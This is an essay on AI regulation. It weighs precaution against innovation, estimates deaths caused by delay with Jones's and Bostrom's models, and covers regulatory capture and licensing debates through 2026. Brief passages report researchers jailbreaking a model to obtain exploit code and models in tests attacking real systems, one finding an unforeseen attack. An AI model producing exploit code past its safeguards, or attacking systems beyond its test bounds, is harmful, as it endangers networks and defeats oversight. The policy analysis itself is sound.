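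Russell was wrong to think that only a world government could prevent catastrophe, and people who now say the same about AI should keep his mistake in mind. But humanity's survival doesn't prove that the danger was small, just as survival wouldn't prove it in Caplan's bet. If the chance of a fatal nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, humanity would still have had about a 61 per cent chance of reaching 2000. Countries also didn't survive by leaving nuclear technology to permissionless innovation. Governments kept control of the weapons and restricted the uranium, which is one of the exceptions Thierer's book allows.

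### American leadership or a treaty

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025), technology-policy researcher Keegan McBride and Thierer argue that continued American leadership in AI innovation is the key to global AI safety. They observe that, with a few exceptions, progress in AI has come from or depended on American industry, science, infrastructure and capital.

If AI depends so heavily on American infrastructure, the United States could enforce limits more easily than the 2023 study implies, perhaps with only a few allies. American leadership in AI is also a better defence against a hostile country's AI than against an American company's mistake.

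Some treaty proposals are milder than an immediate ban. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews existing proposals and recommends a conditional treaty. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI Safety Treaty Paper Out* explains that countries would pause AI only when AI safety institutes judged that its risks, including loss of control, had become unacceptable. Countries would give up less by signing such a treaty than by agreeing to stop now. Thierer's objection about compliance still applies, because a government that thought it was winning might reject the institutes' judgment or hide its work.

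### Errors that nobody survives

Wildavsky's argument, like Cochrane's, does not cover extinction, because nobody would be left to try again, as Edison could with another bulb. It also offers little against an engineered pandemic, since the survivors would learn from it only after an appalling number of people had died.

The argument then depends on the exception, and Thierer's different wordings of it give different results. In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he says precaution is easier to justify when harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". The 2023 study gives almost the same list but joins the items with "or" instead of "and", and it adds direct threats to life and limb.

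Aschenbrenner estimates a 5 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from AI over twenty years. If the exception's conditions are joined by "and", it does not cover this risk, because the harm is neither highly probable nor immediate. It would apply only once disaster was both likely and close, when there might be no time left to act. If the conditions are joined by "or", the exception applies already, because extinction is irreversible and catastrophic. But it would then also apply to any technology that someone could imagine causing extinction, however far-fetched the scenario, leaving little of the general rule.

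The most sensible reading treats the list as a set of factors to weigh. Precaution is "most justifiable" when they are present, according to the study, and Thierer's demand for cost-benefit analysis supports this reading. On this reading, the evidence needed depends on how much the restriction costs. Suppose releasing a dangerous model would do $1 trillion of damage. A $100 million test that caught half of such models would be worth its cost if the chance of disaster were above 1 in 5,000, so weak evidence could justify it. A ban that worked perfectly but sacrificed $500 billion of benefits would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 50 per cent, which would take much stronger evidence to establish.

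Thierer's case for putting the burden of proof on the regulator has a more serious weakness for frontier AI, because the developer has the model. If a government cannot require a test until it has compelling evidence of danger, it may never get the evidence that only the test would produce.

### Winter and Bullock's reply

*Radical Optionality*, by the legal scholars Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, is the most developed answer to this problem. They propose that governments avoid overregulating AI now while building the ability to regulate it well later if necessary. They assume there is a real possibility that AI will change the world within ten years at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

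They concede much to the market view. They call the strong precautionary principle bad policy and note that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. They also think that overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that cheap nuclear energy would have prevented. They prefer America's hands-off approach to the early internet to the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. They doubt that restricting AI in democracies would reduce the long-term risk of catastrophe, since authoritarian states would continue the research.

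Thierer also uses nuclear power as a warning, saying America has "precautionary-principled" it out of existence. Winter and Bullock respond by comparing AI to nuclear weapons, which no sensible person wants private citizens to buy freely. They expect some government control of AI because a system as important as they envisage would have major military uses. They suspect that people who would leave everything to the market tacitly doubt that AI will become so powerful. The comparison with nuclear weapons shows only that some regulation is justified, which Thierer already accepts in his exception.

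Their better argument is that a government needs years to recruit experts, arrange secure testing and write flexible powers into law, so it will be too late if it starts when the danger is obvious. A government caught unprepared may impose harsh rules, or incompetent ones that hurt industry without protecting anyone. A libertarian who fears bad regulation therefore has a reason to want competent officials in place before an emergency.

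Winter and Bullock want developers to report on their models to the federal government and, later, to undergo outside audits. They would protect whistleblowers, pay government experts more, and set voluntary standards to protect models from theft. They would also give the federal centre that tests AI models a firm legal basis and more money. They favour rules that take effect only after a specified trigger, such as a model showing a certain dangerous ability. Their plan would give officials evidence without making companies wait for permission to release a model.

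They go too far on cost. They would have governments spend "an almost unlimited amount of money" on preparation, and argue that even a 5 per cent chance of some positive effect would justify a measure many times over. That depends on the size of the effect, since a 5 per cent chance of a trivial improvement may be worth very little and taxpayers have other uses for the money. The case for a well-staffed testing centre does not need such a sweeping claim.

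Free-market readers will worry more that an agency with new powers will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock admit this danger and rely on Congress and the White House to oversee the agency. They also leave broader emergency powers out of their plan, because they think the Department of War abused the ones it already has to punish Anthropic in a contract dispute. That example weakens the case for their trust in oversight, since the department answers to the White House. It does less damage to their main proposals, because an office that only collects reports and tests models has few ways to punish a company.

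## Counting the deaths that delay causes

An agency can do harm by being slow, even if it never punishes anyone. Economists developed this argument about the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new medicine before a company may sell it in the United States. By 2023 free-market writers were applying it to AI, and an economist and a philosopher have since turned it into formal models of how much extinction risk is worth accepting.

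### The invisible graveyard

The FDA can wrongly approve a harmful drug or hold back a good one. If a child dies of a side effect, reporters interview the parents and Congress may summon the officials. The parents of a child who dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured will probably never learn that the drug existed. Officials who want to protect their careers therefore err toward delay.

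*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* gives the example of Henry Miller, who led the FDA team reviewing genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) likewise conclude in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* that the FDA worries far more about causing harm by acting than by failing to act.

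Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason, says that people who die because regulators blocked a drug they needed lie in an "invisible graveyard". His article for the Foundation for Economic Education, *A Deadly Caution* (2015), relies on a study by Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5 per cent chance of approving a treatment that doesn't work. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated what that chance should be if regulators weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of missing a good one. For pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly all patients with advanced disease within five years, it was 27.9 per cent. For prostate cancer it was 1.2 per cent, which is stricter than the current rule. The published version of the study, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), covers 25 of the most lethal diseases.

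Tabarrok thinks even these figures understate the harm caused by caution, because expensive trials discourage companies from developing drugs at all. Doctors also keep learning about a drug after its approval, which reveals mistakes, but rejected drugs are rarely reconsidered.

The best-known estimate of what companies stopped developing comes from a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman of a 1962 law that made companies prove to the FDA that their drugs worked. He estimated that the law cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16. The law was meant to spare patients from useless drugs, and some of the missing drugs would have been useless. But he found that patients lost far more in benefits from effective drugs than they saved on ineffective ones. The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases. His result supports the claim that the law was costly, but because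 he measured the harm in money, it doesn't show how many people died.

### Andreessen and Broughel apply the argument to AI

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote in his Techno-Optimist Manifesto of October 2023 that slowing AI will cause deaths. He called deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

A legislator who votes for a safety test does not intend anyone's death, so murder is the wrong word. But the charge should trouble a libertarian more than most people, because a government that bans a life-saving product uses force to stop others from rescuing the sick, which goes beyond failing to rescue them itself. The same standard would condemn a developer who released a model that killed people.

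James Broughel makes a more careful case in *Rules for Robots*, a 2023 paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute. Like Wildavsky, he argues that precaution carries its own risks. His example is golden rice, which scientists engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, regulatory setbacks delayed it by as much as ten years, which Broughel says caused countless deaths in poor countries. He wants anyone who proposes an AI rule to prove that the problem exists, define success, and compare several remedies, including doing nothing.

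Broughel also warns against "Pascal's mugging", the argument that any sacrifice is worth making to reduce even the remotest chance of human extinction. If the possible loss is large enough, almost any probability of it can justify almost any sacrifice. Broughel therefore demands evidence that the danger is real and that the remedy works before weighing the odds against the loss. This test is good for dismissing far-fetched scenarios, but it works less well against a risk that informed people put at several per cent, as Aschenbrenner did. An event that can happen only once also has no track record to provide the evidence.

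To assess existential risk, Broughel adapts a framework from the debate over the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. He considers whether the danger is scientifically real, how large it is, and whether policy could reduce it at a reasonable cost. He sorts the possible answers into eight scenarios and compares prevention, such as bans and licences, with resilience, which means relying on markets to make society richer and better able to cope. He judges resilience better in four scenarios and prevention clearly better in none, so he concludes that resilience should be the default.

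Counting scenarios proves very little. Resilience is the better policy in four of them, but in those four human-level AI is impossible or harmless, or no policy could prevent the damage, so prevention has no benefit. His table doesn't settle which policy is better when the danger is real and policy could reduce it, which is the case people argue about. The comparison with climate change also weakens his argument, because he accepts that most scientists now agree that the climate is warming, which was in doubt not long ago.

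Broughel makes much the same exception as Thierer, for harm that is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. He thinks the law could reasonably restrict access to AI software that would probably make it easy to produce dangerous pathogens.

### A break-even calculation

The argument about delay needs numbers on both sides. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI, once it arrives, would prevent 1 per cent of those deaths. Delaying it by a year would then cost 600,000 lives. There are about 8 billion people, so the delay breaks even if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by

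600,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0075 percentage points

or about 1 in 13,000. A larger reduction would save lives on balance.

If AI would instead prevent nearly all deaths, a year's delay would result in 60 million deaths, and the break-even point would rise to 0.75 percentage points. For someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5 per cent, the delay would have to remove 15 per cent of that risk. For the more modest AI, it would have to remove only about 0.15 per cent of it.

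The case for delay depends on how much it reduces the risk, not on how large the risk is. Even someone who thinks extinction is 50 per cent likely gains nothing by waiting a year in which nobody learns how to make AI safer.

The calculation also counts all deaths equally, although many of the people who die in any year are old. If AI gave each person it saved ten more years, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person, counting years of life instead of deaths would cut the break-even point to a quarter of its original value. If AI could make old people young again, they would lose as many years by dying as anyone else, and the original break-even point would still hold.

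### Jones on growth and extinction

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. Jones, an economist at Stanford, finds that the answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. He uses a standard formula for well-being:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ)

Here c is a person's consumption, ū is a constant that makes life better than death, and γ measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being without limit. When γ is above 1, well-being can never exceed ū, even with infinite wealth. As Jones (2025) put it in a set of slides, people need more years to enjoy what they have rather than a fourth flat-screen television.

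In his simpler model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Jones says he made up the risk figure for illustration. Society should keep using the AI until

v(c) = g ÷ δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. With these numbers, people should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. In the United States it is worth about six, since economists value a year of life at around $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. The multiple rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose and less need of further gains.

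With γ at 1, the multiple rises so slowly that society runs the AI for 40 years. People become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, society stops after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and have accepted a 4 per cent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent, g ÷ δ is only five. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never start, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3.

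In Jones's richer model, the choice is a single gamble, and AI can extend life as well as raise consumption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the highest one-off chance of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
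| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For γ of 2 or 3, which Jones finds more plausible than 1, it is worth taking much more risk for longer life than for greater wealth. Dying of cancer and dying because of AI are equally bad for the individual, so a lower death rate can make up for some AI risk. Jones discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, and a 1 per cent death rate brings the total discount rate to 2 per cent. Halving the death rate reduces the total to 1.5 per cent, which makes the future worth about a third more and justifies a risk of up to 25 per cent.

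These results weaken the case for racing ahead for the sake of economic growth, but strengthen the case for doing so to cure diseases. However, the model compares using AI now with never using it, so it assumes that a society that declines the risk keeps today's death rate forever. A society that waited ten years for a safer system would lose only ten years of cures. Jones acknowledges that waiting until the risk falls may be best. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* extends the model to cover pauses. According to a correction from August 2025, his original code missed some cases in which a pause was worthwhile.

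The same approach justifies a great deal of spending on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than annual output per person. In most of his scenarios, it is worth spending at least 1 per cent of national output a year on reducing AI risk, even if future generations are given no weight.

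### Bostrom on when to launch

In 2023, Thierer disputed Bostrom's warning against trial and error, but Bostrom has since offered an argument for moving fairly fast. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal disease. Refusing the surgery is also dangerous, because 170,000 people already die every day. Marginal Revolution, the blog Tabarrok writes with Cowen, featured the paper in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

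Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive. They have on average about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it at once therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

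Those limits assume a choice between now and never. Bostrom's next model allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk, and these are some of the waits it recommends:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
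| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The falls in risk are relative, so a 10 per cent fall takes a 20 per cent risk to 18 per cent after a year. The longest waits come when research moves at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and the work is soon done if it is very fast.

The rule behind the table is close to the break-even calculation. Waiting is worthwhile as long as each year reduces the risk by more than roughly the share of people who die in that year. But Bostrom sets that share too high. Because people have about 40 years left on average, he assumes that one in 40 dies each year, or about 200 million people. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.75 per cent of the population. The share is lower than one in 40 because most people alive are still far from old age.

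Putting the actual death rate into Bostrom's formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to about eleven years, if the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Eleven years is somewhat too long, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but his simple model still makes short delays look much more harmful than they are.

Bostrom adds that the best launch date usually moves later if people care less about the distant future, because centuries of extra life are then worth less to them now. It moves earlier if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. Giving extra weight to the interests of people who are old, sick or poor also favours an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

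Bostrom recommends developing the AI system quickly and then, in many cases, pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. Before the system exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they have it, they can test it directly and use its abilities to help make it safe, so a month of work at that stage may achieve far more than a month today. He also shows that it is better to base the launch date on test results than to fix it in advance.

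Bostrom distrusts most ways of imposing a pause. He worries that development might move to military programmes or less careful countries, that computing power might accumulate and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities later, or that a short moratorium might become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions, since that needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. A market-minded reader may like this option too, but Bostrom notes that leads are currently only a few months, which leaves little time for precautions.

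Bostrom says his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself support any particular policy. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. One commenter on the paper predicted that people would quote its surgery metaphor in favour of acceleration while ignoring its assumptions. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a larger moral view, not giving his overall judgement.

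### How far the comparison with drugs holds

The blog Slate Star Codex describes a study of 222 drugs that the FDA approved over ten years, of which only three left the market. A bad drug does limited harm, and doctors can stop prescribing it. FEE's case for leniency depends on this ability to correct mistakes. Like Wildavsky's argument, it does not cover extinction. A company also cannot recall a dangerous model once others have downloaded it.

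Montazerhodjat and Lo's method also favours leniency only in some cases. It allows more error for pancreatic cancer drugs because the patients are desperate and are the ones who take the drug. An AI disaster would harm healthy people who never agreed to the risk. Bostrom could answer that ageing makes everyone a patient, but a healthy 20-year-old, unlike someone with advanced cancer, can wait years for safer AI.

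Counting future generations strengthens the case for delay. If extinction would prevent 80 billion future lives as well as ending 8 billion present ones, the break-even point for an AI that prevents nearly all deaths falls from 0.75 to about 0.07 percentage points. Jones shows that concern for the future can also favour taking the gamble, because later generations would live longer too, but this again assumes that refusing now means refusing for ever. If AI were only delayed, later generations would get both their lives and the cures. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile if future people count and the delays reduce existential risk. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he defended leaving future people out by observing that voters and governments usually give them little weight, but this does not show that voters and governments are right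 to do so.

The medical benefits may not require the most dangerous systems. If specialised AI found effective treatments for ageing, people could wait much longer for superintelligence. In one of Bostrom's examples, if treatments cut age-related decline by 90 per cent, people would lose less by waiting 50 years than they would now lose by waiting ten. He also notes that new treatments must go through long clinical trials. If those trials are the bottleneck, delaying a model by a few weeks may not delay any cure, and someone who wants to prevent deaths from delay might save more lives by speeding up the FDA.

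The number of deaths also depends on how much delay a rule causes. If a 30-day test held back all progress toward an AI that would prevent 1 per cent of deaths, the delay would cause about 49,000 deaths, and the test would break even if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.0006 percentage points. In practice the test would usually hold back one company's newest model while people went on using the others, so it would cause far fewer deaths. A duty to publish a safety plan need not delay a release. Good funding can also shorten delays. In the 1990s the FDA began charging drug companies fees, and *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* credits the reforms of that decade with getting more good drugs approved without raising the share that later had to come off the market.

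Peltzman's result suggests that an approval process can do harm even when delays are short. The main loss he found was of drugs that companies never brought to market, which timing the reviews would not reveal. A costly approval process could likewise discourage a small AI company from building its model. The invisible graveyard is therefore a much stronger argument against an "FDA for AI", which would decide what companies may release, than against a requirement to test a model and report the results.

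## Regulatory capture and the case against licensing AI

Free-market writers also object that an AI licensing agency would end up serving the companies Congress created it to restrain, which economists call regulatory capture. They often combine this objection with claims that officials would block models for political reasons and that poorly targeted rules would make AI less safe. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an agency free of industry influence could still punish a president's critics, and an honest, independent agency could still spend years testing for the wrong danger.

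### How companies capture a regulator

The economist George Stigler set out the theory of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that companies try to use the state's power for themselves because its ability to ban, compel and hand out money can make or ruin an industry. He concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that his article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers now associate the idea with him.

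Regulatory capture depends on unequal stakes. Suppose a licensing rule keeps newcomers out and lets three AI companies together collect an extra $3 a year from each of 100 million customers. If they split the money equally, each company gains $100 million a year and could sensibly spend $10 million of it on lobbyists to keep the rule. A customer who loses $3 has no reason to spend even an hour studying the rule. Customers also find it hard to organise, since each would benefit from a successful campaign without contributing to it. Stigler took this point from the economist Mancur Olson (ProMarket, 2021). A few well-organised producers can offer politicians campaign money, and jobs after they leave office, while most voters don't know the rule exists.

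Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained how such rules win public support. A Baptist wants the state to ban Sunday sales of alcohol because he thinks drinking is wrong. A bootlegger wants the same ban because it shuts his legal competitors for a day. The Baptist gives politicians a moral argument they can repeat in public, and the bootlegger makes money. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle traced the practice back to the weavers of thirteenth-century London, who obtained a clause in Magna Carta that bound everyone weaving cloth in the realm. He concluded that industry and labour want "protection from competition, from technological change, and from losses" (reprinted in Cafe Hayek, 2025).

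Yandle's theory allows that the Baptists may be right about all the harm they attribute to alcohol. Similarly, if a company profits from an AI safety rule, that is a reason to read the rule closely, but it is not evidence about whether the danger is real.

A rule can also favour large companies without anyone intending it. Suppose an AI safety law costs every developer $20 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 40 per cent for a start-up that takes in $50 million, which would probably close. If the closure raises the large company's annual profit by more than $20 million, the company gains from the law. Peltzman makes the same point about the FDA, according to Conversable Economist (2022). He also cites the Dodd-Frank law of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer and drove many small ones out of business.

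Fixed costs matter less at the frontier of AI, where every company already spends heavily. For a developer that trains one $1 billion model a year, a fixed cost of $20 million adds 2 per cent. Licensing can still keep newcomers out because approval is uncertain. If an investor must spend $1 billion before learning whether the agency will approve a model, and the chance of refusal is one in five, an approved model has to bring in $1.25 billion for the investment to break even on average. Law & Liberty's *AI's Future* argued in 2023 that investors would hesitate to back a company that might fail to get a licence. An established company with other products to sell can bear that risk more easily.

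Stigler's "as a rule" is nonetheless too strong, and an essay in ProMarket lists this overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. Peltzman defends the less absolute claim that a regulation may improve health or safety on balance and still damage competition. Free-market writers can use that claim to argue that licensing AI would damage competition, but they still have to show that the damage outweighs the gain in safety.

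### OpenAI's request for a licensing agency

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave critics who warn of regulatory capture an obvious target in May 2023. He told a Senate subcommittee that he would create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as quoted in Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. The agency could also revoke licences. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked for licensing or registration above a capability threshold, with tests before release and published results. He also wanted a broad range of experts and organisations to help write and update the standards.

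Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* called such an agency a terrible idea. At the hearing Altman had agreed that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was "a great analogy" for what he wanted, and Reason replied that the commission had regulated nuclear power nearly to death. Another witness, the AI critic Gary Marcus, favoured approvals like the FDA's but warned that a few big companies might capture the regulator. Altman pointed out that very few companies could afford to train such models, so the agency would have few to oversee. On Stigler's theory, that makes capture more likely, because a handful of companies can organise easily.

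Yandle applied his theory to the episode a year later, in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. He accepted that Altman's warnings might be altruistic, but thought a sheltered market would give OpenAI a chance to shape the standards for everyone else. Microsoft soon endorsed licensing too, and its president, Brad Smith, compared it to a driving licence. Yandle worried most about continuous collaboration, in which companies, officials and interest groups meet indefinitely to steer the technology. In a regulatory "sandbox", for instance, developers test new products under official supervision, and Yandle feared that they would learn what their competitors were building and start to behave like a cartel. He thought traditional command-and-control rules also had problems, but would at least let companies compete within fixed limits. His criticism also applies to Thierer's soft law, which relies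 on the kind of collaboration Yandle distrusts.

The main reply to the capture argument is that much of the industry has fought regulation. Several of the largest developers opposed California's SB 1047, which originally proposed a new state regulator. By May 2025 Altman himself was asking for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). If a licensing agency were a dependable source of profit, OpenAI would have had good reason to keep asking for one.

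This reply refutes the crude view that AI regulation is an industry project, but it is weaker against the subtler view that companies oppose a law while they can stop it and shape it once they can't. Altman's change of tone also fits that view, since Washington had lost interest in licensing by 2025. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from his testimony which motive was stronger, so it makes more sense to judge the proposal by what it would do. A capability threshold would spare most start-ups, but requiring approval above it would discourage those that hoped to challenge OpenAI.

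### The calls to slow down in 2026

Lab leaders gave the theory a new test in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown of AI development. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators work inside their organizations. He also wanted the United States to tighten limits on chip sales to China, and both countries to agree to test models before release. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all supported the essay.

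Reason responded with an article titled "AI Executives Want International Regulation. They Could Just Slow Down Themselves." It noted that Anthropic was preparing to go public and doubted that the evaluators could be neutral. Amodei had modeled his proposal on banking, where the examiners who work inside firms are federal employees, but Reason found a neutral agency hard to imagine given partisan politics and the executive branch's growing reach. It also warned that executives who ask for modest rules cannot control what Congress does with the request. One bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the secretary of homeland security slow or shut down powerful systems.

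David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", quoted in *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, a free-market newsletter essay. He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Then in November Amodei proposed legislation that included outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Sacks called that plan "regulatory capture" too, Axios reported in December 2026.

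Cato's closest answer came in August, in a reply to Senator Bernie Sanders, who had asked the companies to pause. Londoño (2026), in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, argued that a pause would let attackers catch up with the people defending computer networks. Sanders had cited tests in which models attacked real systems. Londoño replied that in Anthropic's and Meta's cases the testers had left internet access on by mistake, and that the right response was to build better test environments. He took a similar incident at OpenAI more seriously because the model had found an attack its testers hadn't foreseen. But building better test environments takes time, and Amodei wanted a slowdown partly to provide that time.

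Reason's suggestion that the companies slow down by themselves is a fair test of their sincerity but a weak policy. A company that slows down alone loses customers to rivals who carry on, without making the world much safer. If competitors agree to slow down together, they risk breaking antitrust law, and economists have good reason to be suspicious of such agreements, since rivals who agree to produce less are forming a cartel. Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

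One way to assess the charge of capture is to ask which companies a rule would hurt. A compulsory wait after training a record-breaking model hurts the leading company most and gives its followers time to catch up. A licence that every challenger must obtain holds the followers back and protects the leader. Sacks's accusation is therefore weak against Amodei's proposed wait, at least while Anthropic is among the leaders, and stronger against any testing rule that applied to smaller companies. The public is divided about motives. *Half the public wants to pause AI* (Ibrahim, 2026), written for Reason, describes a poll in which 51 per cent of Americans thought that industry leaders who warn of extinction genuinely believe it.

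### Rules that could make AI less safe

Some critics who take extinction seriously think regulation could make it more likely. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, by a pseudonymous writer called 1a3orn, imagines how this might happen in four short stories:

- A safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities. Her manager makes her work instead on a federal agency's outdated checklist, which the model fails because it struggles to recognise people with facial tattoos.
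- The agency refuses computing power for a harmless experiment on how models work, while defence contractors that know its forms get theirs.
- After a frightening film, the United States bans most AI work. Within one to four years other countries have caught up, including some that care much less about safety.
- A licensing law outlaws powerful models that anyone can download, and three companies come to produce most of the country's goods.

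The story about downloadable models is mainly about capture, and the others are about safety. 1a3orn calls them archetypes rather than predictions, but strongly expects more than one of the patterns to appear if heavy regulation passes. The essay cites American environmental law as a real parallel to the contractors' advantage, because it has exemptions to speed up oil and gas projects but few similar ones for renewable energy. The stories illustrate how a rule could backfire, but they don't show how often rules do. They also depend on an agency that approves models or rations computing power. A requirement to publish test results would not stop the researcher in the first story from pursuing her suspicion, though it might take up some of her time.

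Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) argues in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that politicians are poorly placed to deal with existential risk because they care mostly about what happens within their borders and before their terms end. When a commenter objected that companies care only about the next quarter's profit, he replied that companies are better than governments at taking the future into account. He gave the example of a farmer about to retire, who won't exhaust the soil because that would lower the price of the farm.

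The example works because the farmer owns the soil, but a developer's share price doesn't reflect harm to strangers that the company could never pay for, such as the $5 trillion attack in Ball's example. Maxwell Tabarrok accepts that companies' incentives are badly misaligned in important ways, but asks whether governments can be relied on to improve them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, answered that supporters of regulation know it often goes wrong but think having none is even more dangerous. Richard Ngo, another commenter, thought few supporters had written seriously about regulatory capture. He feared that strong controls could lead to totalitarianism, or put AI in the hands of governments that would be worse than companies at making it safe.

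Much of this disagreement depends on how high the risk is without regulation, so people who agree about how often governments fail can still reasonably disagree about a law. Suppose a law has an even chance of halving the risk of extinction or backfiring and adding ten percentage points. On average, it would lower an 80 per cent risk to 65 per cent but raise a 10 per cent risk to 12.5 per cent.

### The federal vetting of models in 2026

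Events in June and July 2026 tested the claim that officials would use power over AI models arbitrarily or politically, though the test was an odd one because the United States had no licensing law. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), President Trump was due to sign an order on frontier AI on May 21 but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. That draft would have given the government 90 days to review a model, and industry leaders had argued that this would slow American companies relative to Chinese ones. The order Trump signed on June 2 cut the period to 30 days.

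The signed order left much to officials' discretion. Under the Federal Register text, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, based on a classified test of their cyber abilities. Officials can share the results with developers, but the public cannot read the standard. Agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary scheme, so it did not yet exist when the government acted against Anthropic ten days after the order.

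Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9. Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against such uses, went to the public. On June 12 the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applying export controls to both. It could no longer let any foreign national use them, in America or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

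The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had jailbroken Fable, meaning they had got around its safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. It also argued that withdrawing every model with so narrow a weakness would stop nearly all new releases.

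A senior Trump administration official said that Anthropic had responded recklessly to the problems, Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The administration feared that hostile users would bypass the safeguards and gain access to dangerous abilities. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that the government had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted.

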